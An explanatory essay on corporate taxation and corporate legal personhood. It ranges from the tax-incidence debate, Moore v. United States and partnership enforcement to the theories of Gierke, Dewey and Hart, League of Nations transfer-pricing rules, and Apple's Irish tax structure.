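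The usual defense of the corporate tax, from *Flint*, is that people choose to incorporate and get something valuable for it. That argument was stronger in 1911, because owners can now get many of the same benefits without paying the tax. A limited liability company protects its owners and survives their deaths, and by default it pays no federal income tax of its own. An S corporation, which also generally pays none, has directors and transferable shares as well. The main remaining advantage of an ordinary corporation is that it can sell shares to the public. Congress has taxed most publicly traded partnerships as corporations since 1987, so the corporate tax now works partly as a charge for using the stock market, and a large company that needs public investors has little choice about paying it.

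A more practical reply is that the total tax matters more than the number of taxes. Two taxes that total 39.8% take less than one tax of 45%. Many shareholders also never pay the second tax, the one on dividends. Pension funds, retirement accounts and charities mostly owe nothing on dividends, and foreign investors often owe a reduced rate or nothing. Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin estimated in 2016 that taxable American accounts held only about a quarter of the shares in American companies. For most of the other shares, the corporate tax is the main American tax on the profit, so repealing it would leave much of that profit untaxed.

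The critics' premise also raises the question of who bears the tax, which need not be the shareholders. If a high rate leads investors to build their next factory in another country, workers at home will have fewer machines to work with, and their wages may fall. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2027* says that the gains from corporate tax breaks could go to shareholders, employees, customers or other providers of capital, "depending on economic forces".

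In a 2018 study, Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch estimated how much of the local business tax falls on workers in Germany, where each municipality sets its own rate. They compared wages in municipalities that changed the rate with wages in those that did not, and estimated that workers bore about half of the tax, with low-skilled and young workers affected more. A local tax may fall more heavily on wages than a national one, though, because a firm can avoid it by moving to another town.

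Patrick Kennedy and colleagues studied the 2017 American tax cut by comparing ordinary corporations, whose rate fell sharply, with S corporations of similar size. Pay rose for the best-paid tenth of each firm's workers, especially executives, but did not clearly change for the rest. This is the opposite of the German pattern, so the evidence doesn't settle which workers are affected. The Congressional Budget Office has for years assigned a quarter of the tax to workers and the rest to owners of capital, which is reasonable given this uncertainty. If that is roughly right, the tax is mostly a second tax on investors, as the critics say, but partly a tax on wages.

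The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah defends the corporate tax on grounds that don't depend on who bears it. In *Corporations, Society, and the State* (2004), he argued that Congress adopted the 1909 tax partly to restrain the managers of big companies, and that this is still the best reason for the tax. Managers control enormous sums that belong to other people, and can use them to influence politics, markets and the lives of their workers. A tax on the company reduces what they control, even if it ends up lowering somebody's pension.

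This fits the real-entity theory, in which the company is an agent with its own power. But a flat tax on profit does not target power well. Nora's one-shop corporation pays the same 21% rate as the largest company in the country, while a giant investment partnership pays no corporate tax. The dividend tax also works against Avi-Yonah's purpose because it gives shareholders a reason to leave their money with the managers.

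### Keeping profit in the company

Owners can use a company to put off their personal tax. Suppose a surgeon earns $100 of interest on bonds. If she holds them herself, she owes up to 40.8% and keeps as little as $59.20. If she puts them in a company, it pays 21% and has $79 to reinvest, and she owes personal tax only when she takes the money out. If she dies first, her heirs can usually sell the shares without paying income tax on the gain that built up during her life.

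Congress has tried to stop this since 1913, when its first personal income tax under the Sixteenth Amendment taxed shareholders on their share of the profits of any company formed or used to evade tax. Two modern taxes fall on the company instead, each at 20%. One of them, the personal holding company tax, applies when five or fewer people own more than half of a company and at least 60% of its income comes from sources such as interest and dividends. The surgeon's company would owe another $15.80 on the $79 it kept, and she would still owe tax when it paid her. If the company paid a dividend each year instead, it would avoid the penalty and leave her with $60.20, a dollar more than if she had never formed it.

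The accumulated earnings tax applies when a company with an ordinary business keeps more profit than the business reasonably needs, to help its shareholders avoid tax. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 without having to justify it. The rule is much weaker than the one for personal holding companies, because a growing business can nearly always say that it is saving for new equipment.

Neither rule works well for foreign companies, whose profits the United States mostly does not tax directly. In 1962 Congress adopted subpart F, which taxes American shareholders on certain undistributed profits, mostly investment income, of foreign companies that Americans control. It did not cover these companies' ordinary business profits. By 2017 the companies had accumulated trillions of dollars that the United States had hardly taxed, and Congress imposed a one-time tax on their larger American shareholders.

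Charles and Kathleen Moore were among them. In 2006 they had invested $40,000 in a friend's company in India, KisanKraft, for about 13% of its shares. The company did well and reinvested all its profits. By the end of 2017 the Moores' share of the accumulated profit was about $508,000, and the new tax cost them $14,729, although they had never received a dividend. They sued for a refund, arguing that people have no income until they "realize" a gain, for example by receiving money or selling an asset. They said Congress was instead taxing the value of their shares, and that a tax on property must be apportioned among the states by population, as in *Pollock*.

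The Moores lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by seven votes to two in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that KisanKraft had realized the income when it sold its goods, and that Congress could attribute this income to the shareholders. He cited the act of 1864, partnerships and S corporations as examples of such attribution. The Moores replied that the owners of an S corporation agree to this treatment, but Kavanaugh noted that holders of 49% of the shares can object and still have to pay. Congress can tax either a firm or its owners on the firm's undistributed profit.

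*Moore* and *Moline* together make corporate separateness rather one-sided in tax law. An owner who chooses to use a company can't ask the tax collector to ignore it, but Congress can pass a law taxing the owner on the company's income. The Court did not need a theory of the corporation to allow this in *Moore*, and it said that Congress had always been able to tax either a partnership or its partners.

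Kavanaugh stressed that the ruling covered only profit that the company had not paid tax on. He did not decide whether Congress could tax a company and its shareholders on the same undistributed profit, or whether income has to be realized at all. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Tax Ruling Takes Pains to Limit Scope to Pass-Throughs* (2024) considers what this could mean for legislators who want to tax billionaires on the undistributed profits of their well-known companies. Most of those companies already pay corporate tax, so *Moore* gives such a plan little support.

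### When the firm is not the taxpayer

Taxing thousands of shareholders directly on their company's profit would be cumbersome. The company would have to divide each year's profit among people who had held its shares for anything from a day to the whole year. Shareholders would owe tax on money they hadn't received, and a later correction to the company's accounts would change thousands of personal returns. Taxing the company requires only one return and one payment. This simplicity is probably the main reason the corporate tax has survived a century of criticism. In 2023 it raised $420 billion, or 9% of federal revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Tax System in 2024* (2024).

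Business income in the United States has been moving out of the corporate income tax. In 1986 Congress cut the top personal rate below the corporate rate, which gave owners a strong reason to use pass-through firms. A 2016 study by Michael Cooper and colleagues found that the pass-through share of business income rose from about 21% in 1980 to 54% in 2011. Most of these firms are small, and many are S corporations with few owners, which are fairly easy to tax, but large partnerships are harder.

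According to Fox, Liscow and Love's *The Case for Corporate Tax*, partnerships now earn 35% of American business income, mostly through firms with more than $100 million in assets. The number of large partnerships has quadrupled since 2003. A partnership can be a partner in another partnership, and more than 30% of the large ones belong to structures with at least 20 layers of partnerships. The average large partnership has more than 500,000 partners when its ownership is traced through all the layers.

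To audit a corporation, the IRS has to work out its profit. With a partnership, it also has to trace each share of the profit through the layers of ownership to someone who owes tax on it, all before the legal deadline. The IRS audited only 0.27% of large partnerships in 2019, a far lower rate than for corporations of similar size. Most audits of complex partnerships end with no change to the return, often because time has run out. Even with the IRS's own data, Cooper and colleagues could not trace about a fifth of partnership income to an identifiable kind of owner.

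Fox and colleagues cite estimates that auditing complex partnerships can bring in up to $20 for every dollar spent, so the low audit rate is poor evidence that partnerships report honestly, although an audit that finds nothing might mean that there was nothing to find. Some of the problem is a shortage of auditors, and large corporations can build complicated structures too. But an extra layer adds little to a partnership's tax and makes an audit much harder, so the pass-through rules encourage complexity that makes them hard to enforce.

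Fox and colleagues also think the corporate tax has become less harmful to investment, because firms can now deduct the full cost of much of their equipment at once. Suppose a corporation buys a $100 oven and saves $21 in tax. If the oven earns back only $100, the company pays $21 on that income, so the tax leaves it no better or worse off. The government gains revenue overall only if the oven earns more than $100. Suppose instead that Nora owns the bakery through a partnership. She deducts the $100 in a year when her rate is 37%, and the oven earns it back in a year when her rate is 12%. She saves $37 and pays $12, so she gains $25 from an oven that made no profit before tax. A steady rate prevents this, and it is easier to apply one to a company than to a person whose income rises and falls.

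Proposed remedies include more auditors, a fee that rises with a partnership's complexity, and taxing the most complex partnerships as corporations. The last would be the simplest to enforce, but it would harm some useful arrangements, and firms would try to stay just below whatever threshold Congress chose.

Congress has taken a step in this direction. Under a 2015 law, which took effect for most partnerships in 2018, the IRS can collect the tax it finds in an audit from the partnership itself, generally at the highest rate, unless the partnership arranges for its partners to pay. A partnership can therefore receive a tax bill in its own name even though it owes no income tax on its ordinary profit.

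## Arguments over whether the corporate person is a coherent idea, from 1900 on

Congress has taxed companies for more than a century without settling what a company is. Around 1900, scholars argued over whether a company has a will of its own, and by the 1930s some thought judges should stop asking what a company is.

### Gierke, Maitland and the extra person

The argument came from Germany, which was drafting a national civil code in the late nineteenth century. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny had taught that a corporation is a fiction, which can own property but can't know, intend or do anything. Its managers act for it as a guardian acts for a lunatic. On this view, victims can't sue a corporation for a wrong, because it can't commit one, and the corporation has little basis for objecting to state supervision, because it is a ward of the state.

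The legal historian Otto von Gierke answered that a guild or a company is a living body with its own will, which acts through its officers as a man acts through his brain, mouth and hand. Frederic Maitland, an English legal historian, brought this boldest form of the real-entity theory to English readers in his translation of Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900). In his introduction, Maitland passed on the joke that Savigny had filled the legal world with "hopeless idiots and their State-appointed curators". But he also wondered where Gierke's idea would stop. If a state has a real will, perhaps the Catholic Church has one too, and perhaps even a one-man company has a will distinct from those of "the one man and his six humble associates", a phrase that fits Aron Salomon and his family.

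Maitland made a more cautious case in the lecture *Moral Personality and Legal Personality*. He called a corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit" and argued that when *n* people form an organised body, lawyers have to count *n* + 1 persons. He gave an example in which lawyers failed to count the town as a separate person. In the fifteenth century, the mayor and townspeople of Newcastle gave a bond, a written promise to pay, to the man who happened to be mayor. According to the old report, the bond was void because a man cannot owe a debt to himself.

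Maitland then imagined a country, Nusquamia, that has stopped paying interest on its debts. Its creditors are rightly indignant, but they don't think that each Nusquamian owes them a tiny fraction of the money, and saying that the Nusquamians owe it "collectively" only obscures the problem. Maitland challenged philosophers to turn "Nusquamia owes you money" into a list of duties owed by particular living people. If they couldn't, he thought, they might have to treat the group, like a man, as a basic moral unit.

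The American lawyer Arthur Machen took a middle position in 1911. He accepted that a corporation is a real thing, distinct from its members, but thought that calling it a person was a figure of speech. He also argued that something artificial can still be real, in a line that Dewey (1926) quotes in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*: "an artificial lake is not an imaginary lake." By the same reasoning, Harbor Bread exists even if Delaware created it.

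Maitland himself supplied some of the best evidence against Gierke, in examples of groups that were real without being legal persons. Lincoln's Inn, the London Stock Exchange and the Jockey Club all flourished without being corporations, often with trustees to hold their property. Families are a problem for the theory too, since most have more of a common life than a company does, but the law doesn't treat them as persons.

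### Dewey and the trade unions

In 1904 the British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, called trade unions corporations in Parliament. When a lawyer on the other side objected that they weren't, Balfour replied, "I know that. I am talking English, not law."

In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901, the House of Lords allowed a Welsh railway to sue a union in the union's own name over a strike, although the union was not a corporation. The case cost the union £23,000 in damages.

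John Dewey used trade unions to show that a theory of personality does not determine which side wins a dispute. People had claimed that unions were real persons both to help them and to hold them liable, and others had denied it for the same two reasons.

| | To the union's advantage | To its disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The union is a real person | It has a standing of its own against outside control | Employers can sue it and collect from its funds |
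| The union is only its members | Its funds are harder to reach, because the members don't own them individually | It has trouble bargaining or acting as one body |

Dewey found the same pattern in business cases. A company could claim its property as a separate entity, then argue that it was only a fiction when someone tried to hold it to a duty any human being would owe. The Supreme Court had done something similar in *Hale v. Henkel*, using one theory to protect a company's files and another to deny the company a right to silence.

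This means that a judge who says a union is a real person hasn't yet given a reason for making the union pay. It doesn't prove that all the theories are false, since lawyers will misuse a true theory as readily as a false one. Dewey also criticized the real-entity school for pointing to unwise decisions that courts had reached by treating groups as fictions, and concluding that groups must be real persons. That inference ignored other possibilities.

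He thought "person" in law should simply mean whatever has rights and duties. He compared this to calling a wine "dry", which nobody takes to mean that the wine has the properties of dry solids. He also gave the example of married women, who for a long time could not make contracts under English common law. If several had managed to form a corporation, he doubted that even a committed believer in the aggregate theory would say the corporation couldn't make contracts.

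Dewey argued that the law shouldn't give rights to trees because trees, like molecules, would behave the same way with or without rights, whereas people and companies behave differently when they have them. New Zealand's river complicates this test. Its water flows as it did before the river became a legal person, but the people who speak for it and the people who want to build on it behave differently. If a change in their behavior is enough to pass Dewey's test, the test excludes almost nothing, and the decision to create a legal person depends on whether doing so is useful.

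### Where is a coal company?

In 1917 Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court concluded that the Susquehanna Coal Company, a Pennsylvania corporation, was present in New York, so a plaintiff named Tauza could sue it there. The company had a Manhattan office with a sales agent and eight salesmen, who sent their orders to Philadelphia for approval.

Felix Cohen, an American lawyer, attacked this reasoning in a 1935 article, *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach*. "Nobody has ever seen a corporation," he wrote, and he compared asking where a corporation is to asking how many angels can stand on the point of a needle. According to Hasnas (2010), in *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?*, Cohen thought the court should instead have examined how companies choose the state they incorporate in, how hard it is for injured people to sue them there, and how hard it would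 be for a company to defend itself in many states. The court could then have decided openly who should bear the burden.

Cohen was a little unfair to Cardozo, who did consider the company's office and salesmen in New York. But treating the company as present there obscured a choice about which suits a New York court should hear. A plaintiff who serves a man with court papers in New York can generally sue him there over something that happened anywhere. Once Cardozo had found the coal company present in New York, he held that it too could be sued there over matters unconnected with its New York business. A judge who had asked what was fair might have let a New Yorker sue there over a bad delivery of coal, but sent a miner injured in Pennsylvania to a Pennsylvania court.

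The US Supreme Court came to accept much of this in *International Shoe* (1945). It said that calling a company "present" in a state begged the question, and told courts to consider what the company did in the state and how inconvenient a trial there would be.

A court can assign a company a location without claiming to have discovered it. In an 1859 case, the New York Court of Appeals said it was "expedient" for corporations to have a location for purposes such as tax, and that the location should be definite, to avoid disputes over which of several offices was the main one. The Supreme Court made a similar choice in *Hertz* (2010), when it had to decide which state a company belongs to for the purpose of federal court jurisdiction. *Supreme Court Clarifies Corporate Citizenship Test for Diversity Jurisdiction*, a law firm note, explains that a company is a citizen of both the state that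 incorporated it and the state where it has its "nerve center". The phrase is as metaphorical as any in Cardozo's opinion, but the Court defended it because a simple test reduces litigation.

Waldron (2000), in *"Transcendental nonsense" and system in the law*, argues that technical words are useful because they show how legal rules fit together. Someone who learns that Harbor Bread is a corporation can infer that it can hold a lease, sue the miller and survive Piet's death, without working out each point from first principles. This is a good reason to keep the word, but it doesn't justify the reasoning in Tauza's case, where the judges had to decide whether to add a new rule.

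The argument then subsided for a while. In *The Personification of the Business Corporation in American Law*, Mark finds that the corporation's place in law was no longer controversial after the Second World War, and that scholars turned to the economics of how companies behave.

### Hart's ten pounds

The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought lawyers had gone wrong by asking what the word "corporation" stands for. In his 1953 inaugural lecture, *Definition and Theory in Jurisprudence*, he asked instead under what conditions the sentence "Smith & Co. Ltd owes White £10" is true. *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, an account of his work, notes that Hart credited Jeremy Bentham with this method of explaining a whole sentence rather than a single word.

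Suppose the law lets people form companies and lets an authorised person make contracts in a company's name. Nora and Piet formed Harbor Bread, and Nora, who had that authority, ordered a $10 sack of flour in its name. The miller delivered it, and nobody has paid him. These rules and facts are enough to make it true that Harbor Bread owes the miller $10, and false that Nora does, without any further fact about what a company is. Hart compared this to a trick in a card game, which people understand once they know the rules, without wondering what kind of object a trick is.

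This is also the best answer to Maitland's puzzle about Nusquamia. As Maitland saw, "Nusquamia owes you money" doesn't translate into a list of debts owed by Nusquamians. But we can say exactly when the sentence is true without such a translation, so he was wrong to infer that it might describe a further being.

The method is harder to apply where the law depends on a state of mind. Walker (2015), in *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, observes that any developed legal system has to apply rules about intention and knowledge to persons with no body and no soul. In the *Meridian* case of 1995, for example, two investment managers at a Hong Kong fund company had used its money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand firm without telling the board. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they had such a stake to disclose it. The company said it hadn't known about the stake, because its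 directors hadn't.

Lord Hoffmann, writing for the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, asked whose knowledge should count for the purpose of this law, rather than looking for the company's mind. He chose the managers who had bought the shares, because otherwise a company could avoid disclosure by having a board that paid little attention. He wrote that there was "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that applied to it.

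Hart's approach can't determine which rules a legislature should adopt. When a court has to decide whether companies have a new right, no existing rule supplies the answer, and the judges have to choose. His approach does at least keep them from presenting the choice as a discovery about what companies are.

### Taking personhood apart

Visa Kurki, whose example of Mary Inc. appeared earlier, objects to the usual definition of a legal person as anything that holds rights or duties. Animal cruelty laws arguably give dogs rights, but lawyers don't call dogs legal persons. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), he treats personhood as a cluster of features, which he calls incidents. Some are protections and benefits, such as owning property, being able to sue and being safe from violence. Others are the power to act in law, for example by making contracts, and liability for wrongs.

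A newborn baby has most of the protections of legal personhood but can't make a contract. A company can make contracts through its officers and be held liable for its wrongs, but it has no body for the law to protect. In the American South, the law denied enslaved people nearly every benefit of personhood and still punished them for crimes. Under the usual definition, a duty alone might be enough to make someone a legal person, which is a strange way to describe people who could legally be sold.

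Kurki's account fits the history well. Lamoreaux and Novak stress, in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on American corporations, that corporations always had some aspects of legal personhood but never the full set that human beings have. A fair criticism is that Kurki draws no sharp line between having enough incidents to be a person and having too few. This rarely matters for companies, because courts nearly always decide about one incident at a time. His account also rules out the argument that a company must have some further right because it is already a person.

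### When the board disagrees with its directors

A more modest version of Gierke's idea is still possible. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, argues that some groups really are agents, without any mysterious group mind, because their judgments can't simply copy those of their members.

Suppose Harbor Bread has three directors, Nora, Piet and Ines, who are deciding whether to buy a safety guard for an old oven. They all agree that the company should buy the guard if the oven is dangerous and the guard would work, and that otherwise it should not.

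| | Is the oven dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Piet | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes can be inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes on every question, the company will hold that the oven is dangerous and that the guard would fix it, but it will still decide not to buy the guard. It could not give a burned baker a coherent explanation for that decision.

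The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows. Then Harbor Bread buys the guard, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Or it can vote only on the purchase and give up having a consistent set of reasons. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, counts the members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. To stay consistent over time, a group will sometimes have to hold a view that most of its members reject.

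This result rules out the simplest aggregate theory, in which a company's opinion is just the opinion of most of the people in it. It is less clear whether the result makes the company an agent that deserves blame. In an earlier article, as Hasnas describes it, Pettit argued that a company can be morally responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is better, and can act on the judgment. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez had already attacked a similar argument by the philosopher Peter French. Velasquez held that responsibility belongs to whoever starts an act by moving his own body, and a company has no body to move. That seems too quick, because a general who orders a massacre from his desk is responsible for the killings as well as for writing the order. Hasnas objects on more practical grounds that blaming the company, as opposed to the people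 in it, either makes no difference or does moral harm.

The paradox has little to do with legal personality. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, and nobody concludes from it that a panel of judges should be able to own property. Mary Inc. is a legal person but can't have the problem. List and Pettit think a group agent should have only the rights that serve the interests of individuals, and they don't claim that it deserves the same rights as a human being.

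### Legal debt

Dewey complained that old doctrines which once helped the law to grow "may be obstructive today". Programmers call a similar problem technical debt. In 1992 Ward Cunningham, who was writing financial software, compared releasing hasty code to going into debt. A little debt helps a team finish sooner, but the time it later spends working around the bad code is interest, which accrues until somebody rewrites the code.

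Suppose a billing program was written for customers with one address each. Rewriting it to handle more would take ten days. Without the rewrite, each new feature takes an extra day because someone has to handle the customers with two addresses. Rewriting the program now therefore saves time only if the team goes on to add more than ten features.

"Legal debt" applies the same idea to law, but the term is not established among legal scholars, and to most lawyers it means money that someone owes. Several existing terms come close. The political scientist Steven Teles wrote in 2013 about "kludgeocracy", government by clumsy patches that are each defensible but hard to manage together. Christian Adam and colleagues (2019) use "policy accumulation" for democracies' tendency to add rules faster than they remove them. Corinna Coupette and colleagues (2022) stay closest to the software source, looking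 for "law smells", patterns in legal drafting that resemble the signs of trouble programmers look for in code.

The analogy has an obvious weakness. An exception in a program is usually there because somebody failed to foresee something, while an exception in a statute may be exactly what the legislature wanted. Counting exceptions is therefore not enough, and a fair assessment of a legal rule has to ask three things:

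1. Do its exceptions keep multiplying?
2. Does one principle explain them?
3. What would it cost to replace the rule, compared with keeping it?

The rules for determining a company's citizenship in federal court work poorly. The Supreme Court had to revise its 1809 shortcut in 1844 and 1853, Congress changed the rule by statute in 1958, and the Court adopted the nerve-center test in 2010. No good principle explains why courts ignore the citizenship of a corporation's shareholders but consider that of every member of a limited liability company. Congress could end this difference with a short amendment to the statute, although companies and their opponents would have to adjust to a new rule about which court they belong in.

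### The word "person" in statutes

Statutes commonly define "person" to include corporations. In 1833 the British Parliament did so in a statute on land, where "person" covered a corporate body as well as an individual. In 1889 it adopted a general definition for future statutes, which included "any body of persons corporate or unincorporate". This was wider than legal personality, since an unincorporated club was not a legal person. Maitland thought that Parliament probably had local boards of health in mind, and he hadn't heard of the definition having any effect. Dewey thought it came close to giving up the word, because a term that covers everything leaves the real decisions to particular statutes and cases.

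The American equivalent is the default definition of "person" at the start of the U.S. Code, which comes from the Dictionary Act of 1871. It doesn't apply when the context indicates otherwise, and courts have made exceptions from time to time. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a prisoners' group that wanted to sue over the end of free tobacco for poor inmates asked to be excused from court fees under a law for any "person" unable to pay. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the law covered only human beings. In 2011 AT&T tried to stop a federal agency from releasing documents about it, arguing that this would invade its "personal privacy". The statute defined "person" to include corporations, but the Court rejected the argument, citing "corn" and "corny" as evidence that an adjective's meaning doesn't always match that of its noun.

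In 2012 a Californian named Jonathan Frieman tested corporate personhood by driving in a carpool lane with incorporation papers on the passenger seat. He argued that he was not driving alone, because state law counted a corporation as a person. The traffic court fined him because carrying the papers did nothing to reduce traffic.

One principle explains most of these results. A law covers organisations if its purpose makes sense when applied to them, so a ban on dumping waste covers a chemical company and a carpool rule doesn't. The principle works less well for governments. A federal civil rights law allows people to sue any "person" who violates their constitutional rights under state authority. The Supreme Court decided in 1961 that a city was not a person under this law, reversed itself in 1978, and held in 1989 that a state was not one either. The law's purpose is much the same in all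 three cases. The state won because of a separate concern for the independence of state governments, so the exceptions here do look ad hoc.

Replacing the default rule would cause far more trouble than it prevented. If Congress repealed it, someone would have to check every federal law that uses "person" or "whoever", and companies might escape any law the drafters missed. Congress could instead keep the rule but change the word to "entity", which would avoid suggesting that companies are human. Judges would still have to decide whether a prisoners' club is an entity too poor to pay a court fee.

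## How groups shift profit between their own companies, from the 1920s on

Each company is normally a separate taxpayer, so a group of twenty companies is twenty taxpayers. They all have the same owner, and they can trade with one another at prices the owner chooses.

Suppose the Harbor Bread group owns bakeries through a subsidiary, Harbor North, in a country that taxes profit at 25%. Harbor North makes a profit of $60 million a year and owes $15 million in tax. The group then transfers the Harbor Bread name and recipes to another subsidiary, Harbor Brands, in a country that doesn't tax profit. Harbor Brands charges Harbor North a royalty of $50 million a year for using them. Harbor North deducts the royalty as a business expense, so its taxable profit falls to $10 million and its tax to $2.5 million. Harbor Brands owes no tax on the $50 million. The group sells the same bread and earns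 the same $60 million, but pays $12.5 million less tax.

The rules on profit shifting between companies in the same group are nearly a century old. Under separate-entity accounting, a tax office treats each company in a group as an independent firm when calculating its profit. The tax office can replace the prices that the companies charge one another with arm's-length prices, which are those that unrelated firms would have agreed.

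### Why the League of Nations chose separate accounts

Governments raised their tax rates during and after the First World War and taxed any foreign business they could reach. Carroll (1939), in *Prevention of International Double Taxation and Fiscal Evasion*, describes how a firm that made goods in one country and sold them in another could owe tax on the same profit in several countries. The country of sale claimed all the profit above the cost of production, the country of production claimed most of that same profit, and the country with the head office might claim all of the firm's profit. Together these taxes often took more than half of a firm's income.

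Some tax offices also demanded the accounts of the whole worldwide business, so that they could tax a share of the total profit. A firm might have to prepare its accounts in several languages and under several sets of rules, and each office tended to conclude that most of the profit belonged to its own country. Firms commonly responded by forming a local subsidiary with its own books. But when a subsidiary reported losses, officials sometimes argued that it was a mere "organ" of its parent, or that the two formed an "economic unity", and taxed the parent anyway. Firms were therefore using the separate personality of subsidiaries to avoid double taxation before the practice became notorious as a way to avoid tax altogether.

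The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, began studying the problem in 1921. Its 1927 draft treaty counted a foreign firm's local affiliate as one of the firm's own places of business, which would have let the local tax office tax the foreign firm itself. Government experts removed this provision in 1928, accepting that affiliates were "independent legal entities".

The question of how to divide a firm's profit between countries remained. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for a study by Mitchell Carroll, an American lawyer, who visited 27 countries and published his report in 1933. According to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, he identified two main methods, separate accounting and formulary apportionment, and no country used only one. Formulary apportionment, which divides a business's total profit among places by a formula, was the primary method in Spain, the Swiss cantons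 and several American states.

The League's Fiscal Committee turned Carroll's report into a draft treaty. For a firm with a foreign branch, it set out four steps:

1. The local tax office starts with the branch's own accounts.
2. It corrects any internal price that differs from the arm's-length price.
3. If the accounts are unusable, it estimates the profit as a percentage of the branch's sales, by comparison with similar businesses.
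4. If that fails too, it takes a share of the firm's total profit from the activities in which the branch took part, using factors such as sales, assets and payroll.

Even in the fourth step, the tax office had to choose factors that would bring the result as close as possible to that of separate accounts. Another article let a country recapture profit that a local subsidiary had diverted to its foreign parent through artificial prices, but not merge the two companies' income. So the committee had foreseen something like Harbor North's royalty, and expected tax offices to correct the price.

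Carroll writes that the committee was "definitely opposed" to treating a firm as a whole and giving each country a share of the profit. The committee's main reason was the burden of supplying head-office accounts to every tax office. That reason has weakened, since large groups now prepare a single set of accounts for their investors. The other difficulty was that each country would favor whatever formula gave it the largest share, which is just as true today.

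Business also influenced the decision. Jogarajan, in *The League of Nations and International Tax in the 1930s*, finds that the International Chamber of Commerce played an important part in drafting Carroll's report. Carroll regarded the report as a joint publication of the Chamber and the League until League officials changed the wording. But business did not simply impose the result on governments, since 33 of them commented on the draft treaty and the committee saw no need for fundamental changes. In 1929 the Chamber asked for a rule on subsidiaries, but the committee postponed the question because it affected few cases.

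Too few governments wanted a single treaty for all countries, so the committee circulated its draft as a model for treaties between pairs of countries. Jogarajan notes that more than 3,000 such treaties now exist, built on a model that the League published in 1928.

### The price of a name that nobody else uses

The arm's-length rule works well for flour. If Harbor North buys flour from another company in the group, the tax office can check what independent bakeries pay for the same grade. It can't make that check for the Harbor Bread name, because nobody outside the group has ever paid to use it. Other bakery brands may have licensed their names, but royalties can differ greatly between a famous brand and an obscure one, and the dispute is about how valuable the Harbor Bread name is.

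Asking what independent firms would have agreed doesn't settle it either. If the bakeries would earn $20 million a year without the name instead of $60 million, an independent operator would pay up to $40 million for it. If Harbor Brands has no other customer for the name in that country, it would be better off accepting any payment than leaving the name unused. Two unrelated firms might therefore agree on any royalty between zero and $40 million, and Harbor North would owe between $15 million and $5 million in tax accordingly. The tax office can reject the $50 million royalty because no independent operator would pay so much, but it can't show that $10 million is right and $35 million is wrong.

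Independent firms would bargain over that range, because each extra dollar for one would be a dollar less for the other. Harbor North and Harbor Brands have the same owner, who cares how they divide the money only because of the tax. Unrelated firms might also never have made the deal. A baker who had spent thirty years building up a name would be unlikely to hand it to a company with no staff and then rent it back.

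Patents add a problem of timing. Suppose the group's researchers invent a new yeast, and the group sells the patent to Harbor Brands before anyone knows whether the yeast will work commercially. If the patent has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $500 million and is otherwise worthless, a fair price is about $50 million. If the chance is one in two, the fair price is $250 million. If the yeast succeeds, its profits will go to the zero-tax country for years. A tax official looking back will have to prove what the odds were on the day of the sale, even though the people who knew most about them worked for the group.

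### Loans and companies resident nowhere

Since interest is usually deductible and dividends are not, groups can also shift profit by lending between their own companies. Suppose Harbor North pays no royalty, but a finance subsidiary in the zero-tax country has lent it $500 million at 6%. Harbor North deducts $30 million of interest and owes $7.5 million in tax instead of $15 million. If the group had invested the $500 million in Harbor North's shares instead, the dividends would not have reduced its tax.

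An arm's-length interest rate is easier to find than an arm's-length royalty, because banks lend to bakeries every day. It is harder to tell whether a bank would have lent this bakery business so much. The League's committee faced the same problem with banks, whose branches lend to one another. It assumed that every branch needed some permanent capital and refused a deduction for interest on that part of its funding. Many countries later limited how much a subsidiary could borrow from its own group.

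Groups also exploit differences in how countries decide where a company is resident. The United States treats a company as resident where it is incorporated, while Ireland for many years looked mainly at where the directors controlled it. An Irish company controlled from California could therefore be resident in neither country. It might still owe tax on business done through a local branch, but no country would tax its worldwide profit on the basis of residence.

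### Apple and Ireland

Apple's Irish structure relied on the location of intellectual property and the gap between residence rules. The American parent, Apple Inc., owned a chain of subsidiaries that included Apple Operations Europe, which made computers, and Apple Sales International, which sold Apple's products. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), both were incorporated in Ireland but neither was tax resident there.

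Under a cost-sharing agreement dating from 1980, Apple Inc. kept legal ownership of the group's patents and other intellectual property, and the two Irish companies received licences to use them outside North and South America. The Irish companies paid no royalty but contributed to the cost of research, including about $2 billion in 2011, according to the European Commission's *State aid* (2016). Under the contract, a customer who bought an iPhone in a Paris shop was buying it from Apple Sales International, so the profit went to Ireland without any French company having to transfer it.

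The group divided the profit again inside Apple Sales International. The company had an Irish branch, which bought, shipped and sold the products, and a "head office", which had no employees or premises and was not in any country. The head office's only activity was holding occasional board meetings. Ireland taxed only the branch's profit, and two official letters, called tax rulings, set that amount.

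In the first ruling, in 1991, the Irish authorities accepted Apple's proposal to set the taxable profit of the sales company's branch at 12.5% of its operating costs, excluding the cost of the goods it resold. A branch with €80 million of such costs would have a taxable profit of €10 million, whether the company made €100 million or €10 billion from its sales. The computer company had a similar formula. A second ruling revised both formulas in 2007, again on terms Apple had proposed.

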